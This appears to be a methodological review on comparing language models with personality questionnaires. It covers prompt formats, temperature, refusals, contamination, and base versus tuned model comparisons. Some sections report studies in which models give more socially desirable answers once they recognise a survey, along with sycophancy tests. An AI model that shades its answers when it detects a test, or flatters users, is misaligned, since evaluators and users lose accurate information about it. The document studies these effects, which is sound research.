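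A failed check limits what the researcher can conclude about the trait, but the answers are still useful data. Suppose that in the experiment with two tuned copies, the first copy's raw answers are 0.6 points higher than the second copy's on both forward and reverse items. The estimate of θ is then the same for both copies, and the experiment has shown that the dataset causes a response bias of 0.6 points. This result would help anyone planning to use that dataset in a later comparison.

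## Giving every model the same test

A language model receives a questionnaire as text and returns its answers through software that differs from model to model. Any step in this process can raise one model's score but not another's, which looks just like a difference in the trait. Researchers can hold a condition constant, or vary it and average the results. If they can do neither, they can record the condition so that readers can judge its effect.

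### Between the researcher and the model

Each developer tunes its chat models on conversations laid out in a chat template, a pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. If a model gets another developer's markers, or none, it is working outside the format of its tuning. Its answers may drift towards the middle of the scale, which a reader could mistake for a moderate personality. The researcher should therefore use each model's own template and keep only the content inside it the same. (Base models have no such template and need separate treatment.)

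Printing the final string before testing also helps, because some templates insert a default system prompt when the researcher supplies none. One model then gets a prompt saying it is a helpful assistant while another gets no system prompt, and the first may look more agreeable for that reason alone. Sending every model the same short system prompt solves this for open-weight models. On a closed service, the operator may add instructions that outsiders cannot see, and Fedorinina and colleagues list such hidden settings among the possible influences on their results.

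Hosting companies often store a model's parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory. This changes each probability only slightly, but at temperature 0 the model outputs the most probable option, so a slight change can flip an answer. Suppose a model gives option 4 a probability of 0.41 and option 5 a probability of 0.40. If rounding moves these to 0.39 and 0.42, the recorded answer rises from 4 to 5, although the average of the distribution rises by only about 0.02. Two hosts can therefore return different scores for the same open model. Researchers who run the models themselves can keep the same software and precision throughout, and those who rent access should name the host and prevent the service from switching to another.

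Repeating a test under identical settings shows how much of this noise there is. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave a 120-item Big Five questionnaire to seven models, all released in 2024 or earlier, three times at temperature 0. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answers every time. GPT-4 Turbo repeated its answers on 84% of the items and Llama 3.1 405B on 92.5%. Temperature 0 therefore doesn't guarantee a repeatable test, though the experiment doesn't show what caused the variation.

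Researchers should log the model version and date of every request. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) dates all its tests to August–December 2023, but the full identifiers it lists for its two Claude 3 models end in 20240229, a date in February 2024. A program that records the version and date with each answer would prevent such errors. Researchers should also rotate through the models and prompts within each session, so that an unannounced update can't coincide with a change of prompt. That could have happened in the two rounds of testing that Shao and colleagues ran ten weeks apart.

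### Wording, options and earlier answers

Sandhan and colleagues also changed one feature of the test at a time, testing three variants of each. The table gives the percentage of items that got the same score under all three variants when the model saw each item alone. Three random answers on a five-point scale would all match 4% of the time.

| What changed | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
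|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Temperature (0.5, 1, 1.5) | 71 | 90 | 72 | 40 | 88 |
| Wording of the options | 69 | 59 | 25 | 39 | 49 |
| Order of the options | 45 | 37 | 24 | 8 | 33 |
| Instructions | 53 | 46 | 26 | 39 | 13 |
| Wording of the items | 54 | 58 | 28 | 55 | 47 |

For four of these five models, every change of wording or order altered the answers more than the changes in temperature did. Many of these differences on single items will cancel out in a trait score, but not when they all go in the same direction, as when a model tends to pick whichever option comes first. Researchers should therefore rotate the order of the options across repetitions. A test can also be designed to be less sensitive to such changes. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological testing of models, reports that option order has little effect on TRAIT, a personality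 test built for language models.

Findings conflict on how much the order of questions affects scores. *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (2025) reports in one version that reordering the questions moves scores by an average of 20% of the scale. The abstract of the AAAI version reports only that reordering can cause large shifts. Sandhan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo kept stable profiles under three orderings, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted markedly, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped together.

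Item order matters mainly when the model can see its earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues tested this by falsifying the history to show the neutral option as the answer to every previous item. Before the change, all models chose that option only two or three times in 120 items. Afterwards, the two GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it for every item. So when items share a context, one odd early answer can affect the rest of the profile.

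Keeping the history nevertheless made most models more consistent, and raised GPT-4 Turbo's agreement across option orders from 45% to 91%. *Persistent Instability* and an earlier workshop paper, *LLMs and Personalities*, report that conversation history can instead increase variability. Question order may explain the conflict. Sandhan and colleagues kept the same order in all three runs, so the model saw the same questions before each item. The other two studies also shuffled the questions, which gave each run a different history. In either case, higher agreement is a poor reason to keep the history, because a model that copies its earlier answers will give consistent answers whatever its traits.

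Sending one item per request avoids this problem and suits a comparison of defaults, but it is less informative about models in long conversations. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), scores on an eating-disorder questionnaire rose over a neutral nine-exchange dialogue in four of five models. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that models with assigned personas barely changed their self-reports between turns 6 and 18, while observers' ratings of the most intense personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format. A researcher interested in extended use therefore has to test models after a conversation of fixed length and rate their behavior as well as score their questionnaire answers.

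### Temperature, reasoning and scoring

Temperature can change a model's average answer as well as the spread around it. At temperature T, the probability of each option is proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at temperature 1. If a model gives option 5 a probability of 0.7, option 4 0.2 and option 3 0.1 at temperature 1, it always answers 5 at temperature 0. Its average is 4.6 at temperature 1 and 4.4 at 1.5, because an answer at the top of the scale can only move down. If two services have different default temperatures, the higher default will make a model look more moderate. Researchers should use the same temperature for every model where the services allow it. Those studying products as customers find them can keep the defaults but should report them.

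A researcher with access to the probabilities can compute the average without sampling, by multiplying each option number by its probability and adding the results. This removes sampling noise but can hide refusals. Suppose the five digits together have a probability of 0.10 and the remaining 0.90 goes to words that begin a refusal. Rescaling the digits to sum to 1 might give a score of 4.2 for a model that would usually have refused. Researchers should therefore report the total probability of the valid options beside the score. Many closed services don't return these probabilities, and a study that uses probability scores for open models and text answers for closed ones confounds the scoring method with the type of model.

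Probability scoring is also awkward when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the answer then depends on the reasoning it produced. Reasoning doesn't reliably steady the scores, and *Persistent Instability* reports that it can make them more variable. Shao and colleagues did not enable reasoning mode for any of their nine models and capped each output at 32 tokens. This is a reasonable way to equalise the test, but such a short cap would cut off any model that still reasons at length, and the scoring program would record a missing answer. If reasoning can't be turned off for some models, it is better to compare those models separately.

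### Identical prompts and equivalent prompts

Giving all models the same words can make a comparison unfair, because tuning has made each model respond to some phrasings more than others. A sentence that works as a neutral instruction for one model can push another toward a particular answer. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) found that three prompts with the same meaning gave the same model significantly different scores.

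A simple model of the score separates the harmless part of a prompt's effect from the harmful part:

score = model effect + prompt effect + (model × prompt) effect + noise

The prompt effect shifts every model's score equally, so it cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's, but the interaction between model and prompt remains. With P prompts and R runs of each, the error variance of the difference between two models is 2(s²/P + e²/(PR)), where s is the standard deviation of the interaction and e is that of the noise.

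If s is 0.3 points and e is 0.2, running one prompt 100 times gives a standard error of 0.43 for the difference. Running ten prompts ten times each takes the same number of requests and reduces the standard error to 0.14. Repeating one prompt mostly gives a more precise measure of that prompt's own effect on the scores.

Averaging over a shared set of prompts makes sense when the claim is about a model in general and there is no reason to prefer one wording. The researcher should fix the set before seeing any scores and publish the range along with the average. Averaging makes less sense when the claim is about a product with a known system prompt, because the product won't be used with the other prompts. Fedorinina and colleagues tried several prompts and kept the one with the fewest refusals and the most usable answers, without looking at the psychological scores. This protects against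 choosing a prompt for the scores it produces, but the study still rests on one wording.

Language is a harder case, because translated questions may not mean quite the same thing. Shao and colleagues found that testing in Chinese tended to raise scores for loyalty, authority, dominance and extraversion and lower those for fairness, agreeableness and emotional stability. The size of the shift varied by model and was smallest for GPT-5.4. The design can't separate the effect of the translation from a change in the model's behaviour in that language. Researchers should report each language separately, since an average over Chinese and English doesn't correspond to any condition they tested.

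### Unanswered items

Shao and colleagues provide the most detailed record of what models decline to answer. They gave nine models seven instruments, covering personality, moral foundations, cognitive style, utilitarian judgement, moral disengagement, social dominance and sadistic impulse. They planned to ask each model 157 items five times in each of two languages, for a total of 14,130 questions, each in its own request. Overall, the models left 13.3% of the questions unanswered, with rates of 17.2% in English and 9.5% in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left 1.94% unanswered and DeepSeek-V3.2 left 37.81%. Every model left more questions unanswered in English than in Chinese.

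The share of items that models left unanswered also varied by trait. It was among the highest for two of the Big Five, emotional stability (27%) and extraversion (25%), which were measured on the same questionnaire. It was under 3.4% for dominance and sadistic impulse.

A declined item can raise one model's mean after tuning, and declined items can also give different scores to two models that would answer every item the same way. For example, on a ten-item emotional stability scale, both models might answer 5 on each of five items about conduct under pressure and 2 on each of five items about feelings. The first model answers everything and scores 3.5. The second declines four of the items about feelings, so its mean over the other six is (25 + 2)/6 = 4.5, one point higher.

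Comparing only the items that both models answered gives 4.5 for each, which correctly shows no difference on those items but leaves out the declined ones. Filling in the lowest and highest possible answers for the declined items puts the second model's score somewhere between 3.1 and 4.7. Since that range includes the first model's 3.5, the researcher can't tell which model scores higher. Declined items can also upset the balance between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, which is meant to keep response bias out of the score. If the scale began with five of each kind and the four declined items were all reverse-keyed, two thirds of the model's response bias would enter its score.

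The rate of missing answers depends on the procedure too. Shao and colleagues' prompt told the models to answer "N/A" to items with no stable equivalent in an AI, but the program treated that answer as unusable and sent the item again, up to a limit of five attempts. A model that declines an item half the time, independently on each attempt, will decline all five only 3% of the time. If it declines 80% of the time, that rises to 33%. The retries therefore hide moderate reluctance almost completely, and the answers they add come from models that had already used a permitted option. Reporting the rate of missing answers on the first attempt would show this reluctance.

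Studies should count refusals separately from answers that their software can't read, because a refusal is part of the model's behavior. Fedorinina and colleagues had the most missing results, 53, for DeepSeek-R1, and attributed them to answers in a format that their program couldn't read. A better parser might have recovered many of them.

### What repetition can't show

The nine services answer in reproducible ways. Shao and colleagues found high agreement between repeated runs. A classifier trained on four of the runs identified which service had produced the fifth with about 81–83% accuracy from the answers and 67–78% from the pattern of missing answers alone, compared with 11% for guessing.

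But each run used the same items in the same order with the same response options. Any tendency to choose high numbers, or a certain position in the list, recurs in every run and raises the agreement between runs. In Fedorinina and colleagues' study, o4-mini's output gave its rule as "always '1'", on the grounds that it had no real self to report on. Such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but a model that did follow this rule would give identical answers in every run.

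*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients* assigned models the profiles of patients whose questionnaire scores were published, so it can compare repeatability with accuracy. Over 50 runs, the standard deviation averaged only 2–4% of the mean for five of six models, and 30% of item-condition combinations gave the same score every time. However, the models' scores were higher than the published values.

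Repeating the test also doesn't increase the sample size for comparing Chinese and international providers, which remains nine models. Shao and colleagues therefore average the runs before testing the difference. They compare the observed gap with the gaps from all 84 ways of choosing three models out of nine, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/84, or 0.012. After their correction for testing 20 dimensions, at least five would have to reach that minimum for any to count as significant.

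All three Chinese models left more items blank overall than any of the six others, which is the most extreme split possible. But each group contains only three companies, and the split could come from anything else those companies do differently rather than from their origin, so Shao and colleagues rightly call the comparison exploratory.

### Whether models know the questionnaire

Popular questionnaires are widely available online, along with their scoring keys and articles about them. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues tested 21 models on four of them: a Big Five inventory, a values questionnaire, a moral foundations questionnaire and a scale of dark traits such as narcissism.

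The researchers measured contamination in three ways. To test item memorisation, they gave a model the questionnaire's name and an item number, asked it to reproduce the item, and measured how similar its version was to the original. They also blanked out an item's most important word and asked the model to fill it in. To test memorised scoring, they asked which trait an item measures and how many points each option earns. To test target matching, they gave the model an item and a target score, and recorded how far its answer fell from the target.

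| | Similarity to real item | Missing word found | Item matched to trait (F1) | Error in points per option | Error in hitting target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
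| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 2.29 | 0.60 |
| Average of 21 models | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The GPT-5, Claude and GLM families showed the most consistent signs of contamination, and Llama showed fewer. The Big Five and values questionnaires were more contaminated than the other two questionnaires.

The paper concludes that models recall the items, have learned how they are scored and can produce a desired score. The evidence for recall is weaker than this suggests. The average model's reconstruction has a similarity of 0.31 to the real items, no closer than a generic definition of the trait, at 0.32. Ten of the 21 models exceed that baseline, several of them barely, though GPT-5 clearly does.

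A model can match items to traits without having seen the questionnaire, since anyone who knows English can guess that "talkative" belongs to extraversion. Matching targets doesn't depend on recall either, and may only require following instructions well. Qwen3 14B reconstructs items poorly but matches targets almost as well as GPT-5, while GPT-4o reconstructs items better than most models but misses its targets by 0.77.

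The study covers only English items and doesn't test whether contamination changes models' scores when they aren't given a target. To test that, a researcher would have to compare answers to old and newly written items with the same meaning, or add a questionnaire to the training data of one of two otherwise identical models.

### Socially desirable answers

Models' knowledge of a test matters most if it leads them to give more flattering answers. Salecha and colleagues gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items, each in a new session. As the batches grew, GPT-4's scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points, and its neuroticism score fell by 0.85. The average shift was 1.20 times the standard deviation of human scores, which measures how much people typically differ from the average.

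Two further tests suggest that the effect comes from models recognizing the survey. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time when shown five random items, while PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 did so 55% and 45% of the time. When the prompt said that the question came from a Big Five survey, a single item shifted GPT-4's answers about as much as a batch of five. The effect persisted with paraphrased items, in random order and at temperatures from 0 to 1.2.

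A tendency to agree explains only part of the shift. GPT-4's shift was 0.76 points when all items were positively keyed and 0.37 points when all were reverse-keyed. If agreement pushes these two results in opposite directions, their average of about 0.57 points is the part that agreement can't explain.

The shift also confounds comparisons, because its size varies by model. When the number of items per prompt rose from 1 to 10, Llama 3's scores moved 0.67 points towards the desirable end and Llama 2's only 0.12. Batch size alone could therefore change the gap between the two models by more than half a point. Sending one item at a time isn't a full remedy, since the prompt may still reveal that the model is being tested. For example, Shao and colleagues sent single items, but every request named the questionnaire.

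All of Salecha and colleagues' models date from 2024 or earlier, but more recent studies support parts of the finding without repeating the experiment. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compared GPT-4.1 mini and two Llama models with respondents to an American election survey, and all three models leaned further towards socially desirable answers than the respondents did. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. They assigned each model 50 personas and told it either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. When the models were told to impress, their rating-scale scores on all five traits moved in the desirable direction in all nine models. Newer models can evidently present themselves favourably when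 told to, but how far they do so unprompted when they recognise a questionnaire remains uncertain.

### Choosing a remedy

Paraphrasing the items is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. It prevents exact recall, but Salecha and colleagues found similar desirability effects with paraphrased items, and rewording adds its own variation, as the last row of Sandhan and colleagues' table shows. Writing new items does more to keep memorized answers and scoring keys from affecting the results. However, the human norms no longer apply, and a model can still link a new item about tidiness to conscientiousness. *Persistent Instability* found that questionnaires adapted to language models were about as unstable as the originals.

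Okada and colleagues use forced choice to address desirability. They paired almost equally flattering statements about different traits, such as one on sociability with one on orderliness, and asked which described the respondent better. When the models were told to impress, scores shifted significantly for only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and trait, compared with all 45 on rating scales. But the forced-choice scores tracked the assigned personas somewhat less well than the rating-scale scores did, though most correlations stayed above 0.5. This may be partly because there were 30 answers instead of 60.

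Forced choice is harder to use for comparing defaults. If each choice gives a point to one trait at the expense of another, every model gets the same total, and no model can score higher than another on all five traits. Okada and colleagues avoid this with a statistical model fitted to the answers of many personas. A model without a persona is a single respondent, so the researcher would have to use item parameters estimated from persona data and assume they still apply.

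Scenarios describe a situation and ask what the model would do, which makes the trait being tested less obvious. The best-looking option may still be obvious, though, and a long scenario adds details that may affect models differently. Behavioural tasks record what a model does, such as how much it contributes to a shared fund, instead of how it describes itself. Well-known tasks appear in training data just as questionnaires do, so the story and payoffs should be new. A task may also measure something narrower than the questionnaire did, so the two can rank models differently even if neither is contaminated.

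A practical way to compare models' defaults is to give them a balanced questionnaire, one item at a time and without naming it in the prompt, and a behavioural task with new content. If adding the questionnaire's name to the prompt changes the models' ranking, recognition is affecting the comparison, and the researcher can measure by how much.

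## Comparing base models with their tuned versions

A fair test still leaves open which models to compare. To find out what tuning does to a trait, a researcher can score a base model and the tuned model that its developer made from it, subtract the first score from the second, and repeat this for several families. Within one family, the two scores are

base = μ + f + noise

tuned = μ + f + τ + t + noise

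Here μ is the general average, and f is the family's stable difference from it, whatever the source (corpus, architecture, size). The average effect of tuning is τ, and t is how much the effect in this family differs from τ. Subtracting the base model's score from the tuned model's removes f and leaves τ + t + noise.

The table shows invented agreeableness scores for four families.

| Family | Base | Tuned | Difference |
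|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 3.9 | +0.3 |
| B | 2.8 | 3.0 | +0.2 |
| C | 3.2 | 3.6 | +0.4 |
| D | 2.4 | 2.7 | +0.3 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.3 | +0.3 |

With all eight models, the group averages also differ by 0.3. But a test that ignores the pairing treats the spread between families as noise and gives that difference a standard error of 0.38, too large to distinguish it from zero. The average of the four within-family differences has a standard error of only 0.04. Missing models are a bigger problem because they can change the estimate itself. Some developers withhold the base model, as Alibaba did for Qwen 3 32B. If A's base model is missing, the other three base models average 2.8, and a comparison of group averages puts the effect of tuning at 0.5. A paired analysis drops family A and still gives 0.3. Comparing the base models of A and C with the tuned versions of B and D would even make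 tuning appear to lower agreeableness by 0.55.

Subtracting a base model's score from its tuned version's score removes only what tuning leaves unchanged. A response bias that tuning creates remains in the difference, so the researcher should estimate the trait and the bias separately for both models in each pair and report how both estimates changed.

### Six pairs in *The Personality Illusion*

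In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested six base models and their tuned versions: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B v0.1 and OLMo 2 7B. They gave every model the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control and goal-directed behaviour). They ran each item three times under every combination of three system prompts and three temperatures, which gave 27 outputs per item.

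The tuned models were more open and agreeable and less neurotic than the base models. Extraversion and conscientiousness didn't change significantly. After tuning, scores also varied less on every trait except agreeableness. The paper's introduction gives the drop as 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, but a figure caption gives 60–66%, so the size of the drop is unclear. In the tuned models, self-regulation rose with four of the Big Five and fell with neuroticism, much as it does in people. In the base models, self-regulation was reliably linked only to conscientiousness and agreeableness. The 2026 listing of *The Personality Illusion* by the International Conference on Machine Learning keeps these conclusions and describes the tuned models' self-reports as more socially desirable, which fits the shift Zierahn and colleagues found.

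Han and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict from six trait scores whether an output came from a base or a tuned model. The coefficients were 1.48 for openness, −1.20 for neuroticism and 0.74 for agreeableness. With the other scores held constant, one extra standard deviation of openness therefore multiplies the odds that the output came from a tuned model by about 4.4. They also report that tuned models are about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness and one lower in neuroticism, but those figures look like rounded logistic coefficients, which don't measure the difference between two group averages.

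A bigger problem is that all runs of a given model share the same training phase, base or tuned, so repeating them adds no evidence about tuning in general. The study has 324 sets of scores, with over 14,000 answers on the Big Five alone if the inventory had its usual 44 items, but these come from only twelve models in six pairs. The regression gives each model its own intercept to allow for the repeated runs, but this doesn't solve the problem. If it treats the twelve checkpoints as separate models, the intercepts alone can predict the training phase perfectly, and the trait coefficients become hard to interpret. If it treats a base model and its tuned version as one model, it counts the 54 runs per pair as separate evidence.

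A simpler analysis would average each model's 27 runs and subtract each base model's average from its tuned version's, leaving six differences per trait. If tuning had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, and all six would have the same sign with a probability of 2/64, or 0.03. With six traits to test, the usual correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/6, or about 0.008. A sign test on six pairs can't reach that threshold even if all six differences have the same sign, though a test on eight pairs could (2/256). So the p-value below 0.001 for openness overstates the evidence. The direction of the change is still plausible, particularly because the much larger panel of Zierahn and colleagues also shifted in the desirable direction.

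The prompts differed too. Han and colleagues ended each question for base models with "My rating is", which makes a number a likely continuation, and left this phrase out for tuned models. This is a sensible way to get base models to answer, but it changed the wording along with the training phase in all six pairs.

### Whether the self-reports predict behaviour

Han and colleagues also gave behavioural tasks to twelve tuned models: the six small ones and six larger ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, after being told that a bad card would cost points and end the game. A word-sorting task measured stereotyping. To measure honesty, they compared the model's stated confidence in an answer with its accuracy, and then with the confidence it stated when reviewing the same answer. To measure sycophancy, they had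 the model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer.

About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were significant, and 52% of those were in the direction that research on people predicts. The percentages for individual traits are consistent with 84 significant associations out of 350, 44 of them in the predicted direction.

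A low rate of significant results, such as this 24%, would be expected even if traits predicted behaviour as well in models as in people. In people, a broad trait seldom correlates above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, and 27 independent runs would detect a correlation of 0.20 only about 17% of the time. But nearly all the significant results should then be in the same direction as in people, and only about half were. Some associations even reversed between groups of models. Higher agreeableness went with less sycophancy in the small models and more in the large ones, and both results were statistically significant.

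Similarly, a persona prompt telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its self-reported agreeableness (coefficient 3.95) but did not significantly change its sycophancy (0.03, p = 0.67).

The percentages come from variation within each model. They show whether a model is more sycophantic in the runs where it describes itself as more agreeable, and those runs differ only in system prompt, temperature and chance. Comparing models requires testing whether those with higher average scores also act that way, and with twelve models a correlation has to reach 0.58 to be significant. Because the base models didn't take the behavioural tasks, the study shows that self-reports changed after tuning but can't show whether behaviour changed too.

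In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the same group (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the Big Five is too broad. They gave 11 models questions about the specific behaviour in each task, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" for the card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. On the fourth task, implicit bias, the correlation was negative. The Big Five again failed to predict behaviour. Only 3 of 88 correlations were significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction.

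Part of the 0.40 link between questionnaire answers and behaviour probably arises because the model's own answers are still in its context. When the questionnaire and the task were given in separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy and remained mainly where behaviour was stable, as with implicit bias. A researcher who wants to claim that tuning made models act more agreeably should therefore give both models in each pair the behavioural task, rather than infer the change from a questionnaire.

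### Nine pairs that disagree

*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) used a different instrument, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Clinicians use its 567 true-or-false statements to assess psychological problems. The researchers scored 15 content scales, such as anxiety, anger and cynicism, and three scales that indicate whether the answers are credible. Each model answered as each of 100 briefly described characters, so its scores are averages over those roles and don't describe its default state. A score of 50 is the average for the language models in the study, and 10 points is one standard deviation.

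*MindShift* reports scores on 15 content scales for nine base models and their tuned versions, and the table shows each model's average. The last two columns show the total shift in scores across the scales when the researchers wrote the relevant trait into the character description.

| Pair | Base | Tuned | Change | Response to description, base | Response to description, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
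| Gemma 2 9B | 59.9 | 43.1 | −16.8 | 1.87 | 4.63 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.2 | 45.3 | −11.9 | 1.54 | 3.83 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 48.8 | 39.6 | −9.2 | 3.24 | 3.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.4 | 40.9 | −8.5 | 0.80 | 2.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1 | 42.7 | −6.4 | 1.43 | 4.26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.6 | 42.1 | −5.5 | 1.46 | 4.35 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.9 | 37.4 | −1.5 | 5.40 | 5.56 |
| Gemma 7B | 47.6 | 52.1 | +4.5 | 3.50 | 2.76 |
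| Falcon 7B | 48.4 | 58.3 | +9.9 | 2.29 | 1.02 |

Vasiliuk and colleagues conclude that the effect of tuning depends on the model family, because it lowered scores in the Llama and Mistral models and raised them in Falcon. Family can't be the whole explanation, though, since tuning raised scores in one of Google's two Gemma pairs and lowered them in the other.

The Falcon result is also doubtful. Its tuned version answered "true" to 96% of the statements, and Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded it from their validity analysis for that reason, but they later suggest that tuning may have amplified its traits. Most of the content scales count a "true" answer as a sign of the problem, so a model that answers "true" to nearly everything will look anxious, angry and cynical. The average change over nine pairs is −5.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −11.4 to +1.3. Without Falcon it is −6.9,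 with an interval from −12.3 to −1.5, so the interval excludes zero only when Falcon is left out.

Scores rose after tuning in only two of the nine pairs, Gemma 7B and Falcon 7B. In those two, tuning also made the model less responsive to the description, while in the other seven it made the model more responsive. Nobody predicted this pattern, and it comes from only nine pairs, so it may be a coincidence. But it suggests that these two exceptions have more to do with how well the tuned models handled the task than with their traits.

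The fall in the other seven pairs could also come from a tendency of the tuned models to answer "false", which would lower their scores on most content scales even if the traits being measured stayed the same. Defensiveness, a scale for guarded and favourable self-presentation, rose in six of the nine pairs. This is consistent with the claim by Fedorinina and colleagues, who had no base models to compare, that tuning causes such answers. But a tendency to answer "false" would also raise Defensiveness scores, because nearly all the items on that scale count when the answer is "false". Reporting the share of "true" answers for both models in each pair would help to tell these explanations apart.

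### When the base model doesn't follow the format

A base model has had little or no training in answering questions, so some of its ratings may have nothing to do with the item. Suppose that a share c of its answers reflects the item and that the rest are random over a scale from 1 to 5. The average score is then

observed = 3 + c(θ − 3)

where θ is the score it would get if every answer reflected the item. Take a base model with c = 0.3 and a tuned version with c = 1, and let θ be 4.2 for agreeableness and 2.0 for neuroticism in both. The base model scores 3.36 and 2.70, and the tuned version scores 4.20 and 2.00. Tuning appears to have raised agreeableness by 0.84 and lowered neuroticism by 0.70, when all it did was teach the model to answer the question.

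This could account for much of what *The Personality Illusion* found. Random answers in the base models would pull their scores towards the middle, make them vary more between runs and weaken the links between traits, and the paper reports the reverse of these effects after tuning. The base models weren't answering entirely at random, since their self-regulation was related to conscientiousness and agreeableness, but c may well have been low. In five of the nine pairs in the *MindShift* table, the base model's response to the character descriptions was only 32–40% as strong as the tuned version's.

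Comprehension items give a direct estimate of c. The researcher adds obviously true statements ("Paris is in France") and an equal number of obviously false ones ("Ice is hotter than steam"), rated on the same scale. A model that can do the task averages 5 on the true statements and 1 on the false ones. If a base model averages 3.6 and 2.4, then c is (3.6 − 2.4)/4, or 0.3. The midpoint of those averages is 3, so the model has no bias toward high or low numbers. If c is the same for facts as for self-descriptions, dividing the distance of the model's trait score from 3 by c gives θ. This also divides the error by c, so an uncertainty of 0.1 points becomes 0.33. When c is this low, it is better to report that the study could not measure the trait in the base model.

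Raising c before testing is better still. Researchers can do this with a few-shot prompt, which puts several answered items before the real one so that the base model continues the pattern. These examples should cover topics other than personality, use every point on the scale equally often, and change order between runs, because models tend to copy earlier answers. The tuned version's prompt should include the same examples.

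Probability scoring also helps, as long as the results include the total probability of the five digits for both models, because it doesn't require the base model to write a digit.

Prompt format can affect the comparison whether base and tuned models share one format or get separate ones. *MindShift* gives every model the same unfinished sentence to complete, which suits base models but differs from the chat format that tuned models were trained on. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, found a shared format impractical for studying writing style. Base models continued a 500-word excerpt, but tuned models tended to summarise it or answer questions from it until they were given a system prompt with an instruction to continue the text.

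Adding a third condition mostly separates the effect of tuning from the effect of prompt format. The researcher tests the base model with an unfinished sentence, the tuned version with the same sentence, and the tuned version again in its chat format. The difference between the first two scores comes from tuning, since the text is the same, and the difference between the last two comes from the format. If agreeableness goes from 3.4 to 3.5 to 4.1, most of the difference that users would notice appears only in the chat format.

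Even if a base model understood every item perfectly, its score would mean something different from a tuned model's. A base model predicts how a text would continue, so its answer to "I am considerate" is a guess about whoever might have written the preceding lines. Tuning narrows those possible writers down to one assistant. This narrowing would make scores vary less between prompts, without necessarily changing their average.

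### Assistant text in the base model

Base models are also becoming less neutral as a baseline. Milička and colleagues note that recent models such as Llama and Mistral may have learned from the outputs of other language models. They treat OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively clean and compare it to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which physicists value because it contains no fallout. Some developers add model-generated text on purpose, as with the instruction examples in Olmo 3's midtraining.

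If a base model saw assistant text in pretraining, the difference between it and its tuned version underestimates the effect of assistant-style training. Suppose a model scores 3.2 on agreeableness before it sees any assistant text, 3.6 at the end of pretraining and 4.0 after tuning. The pair shows a rise of 0.4, half of the total. If another developer used less assistant text in pretraining, its pair will show a larger rise even if both developers tuned their models identically. This could explain why Mixtral's base and tuned versions differ so little in the *MindShift* table, but the study doesn't show what the base model was trained on.

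If the developer has published the training corpus, a researcher can search it for chat transcripts and typical assistant phrases and report their share for each model family. If a checkpoint from before midtraining is available, testing it shows how much of the change came before tuning began. An old base model such as davinci-002 is a poor substitute, because it differs from current models in nearly everything else and has no tuned version with a documented recipe. For most open-weight models, neither check is possible, so the comparison measures only the effect of tuning beyond whatever the base model had already learned from assistant text.

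### Splitting the tuning into stages

A released tuned model has usually gone through several stages of tuning, and comparing it with its base model shows only their combined effect. An overall rise of 0.1 in agreeableness could be the sum of +0.5 from supervised fine-tuning, −0.3 from preference optimisation and −0.1 from reinforcement learning. A researcher who saw only the first and last checkpoints would conclude that tuning has little effect.

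The remedy is to test a checkpoint from the end of each stage and subtract neighbours:

final − base = (SFT − base) + (DPO − SFT) + (final − DPO)

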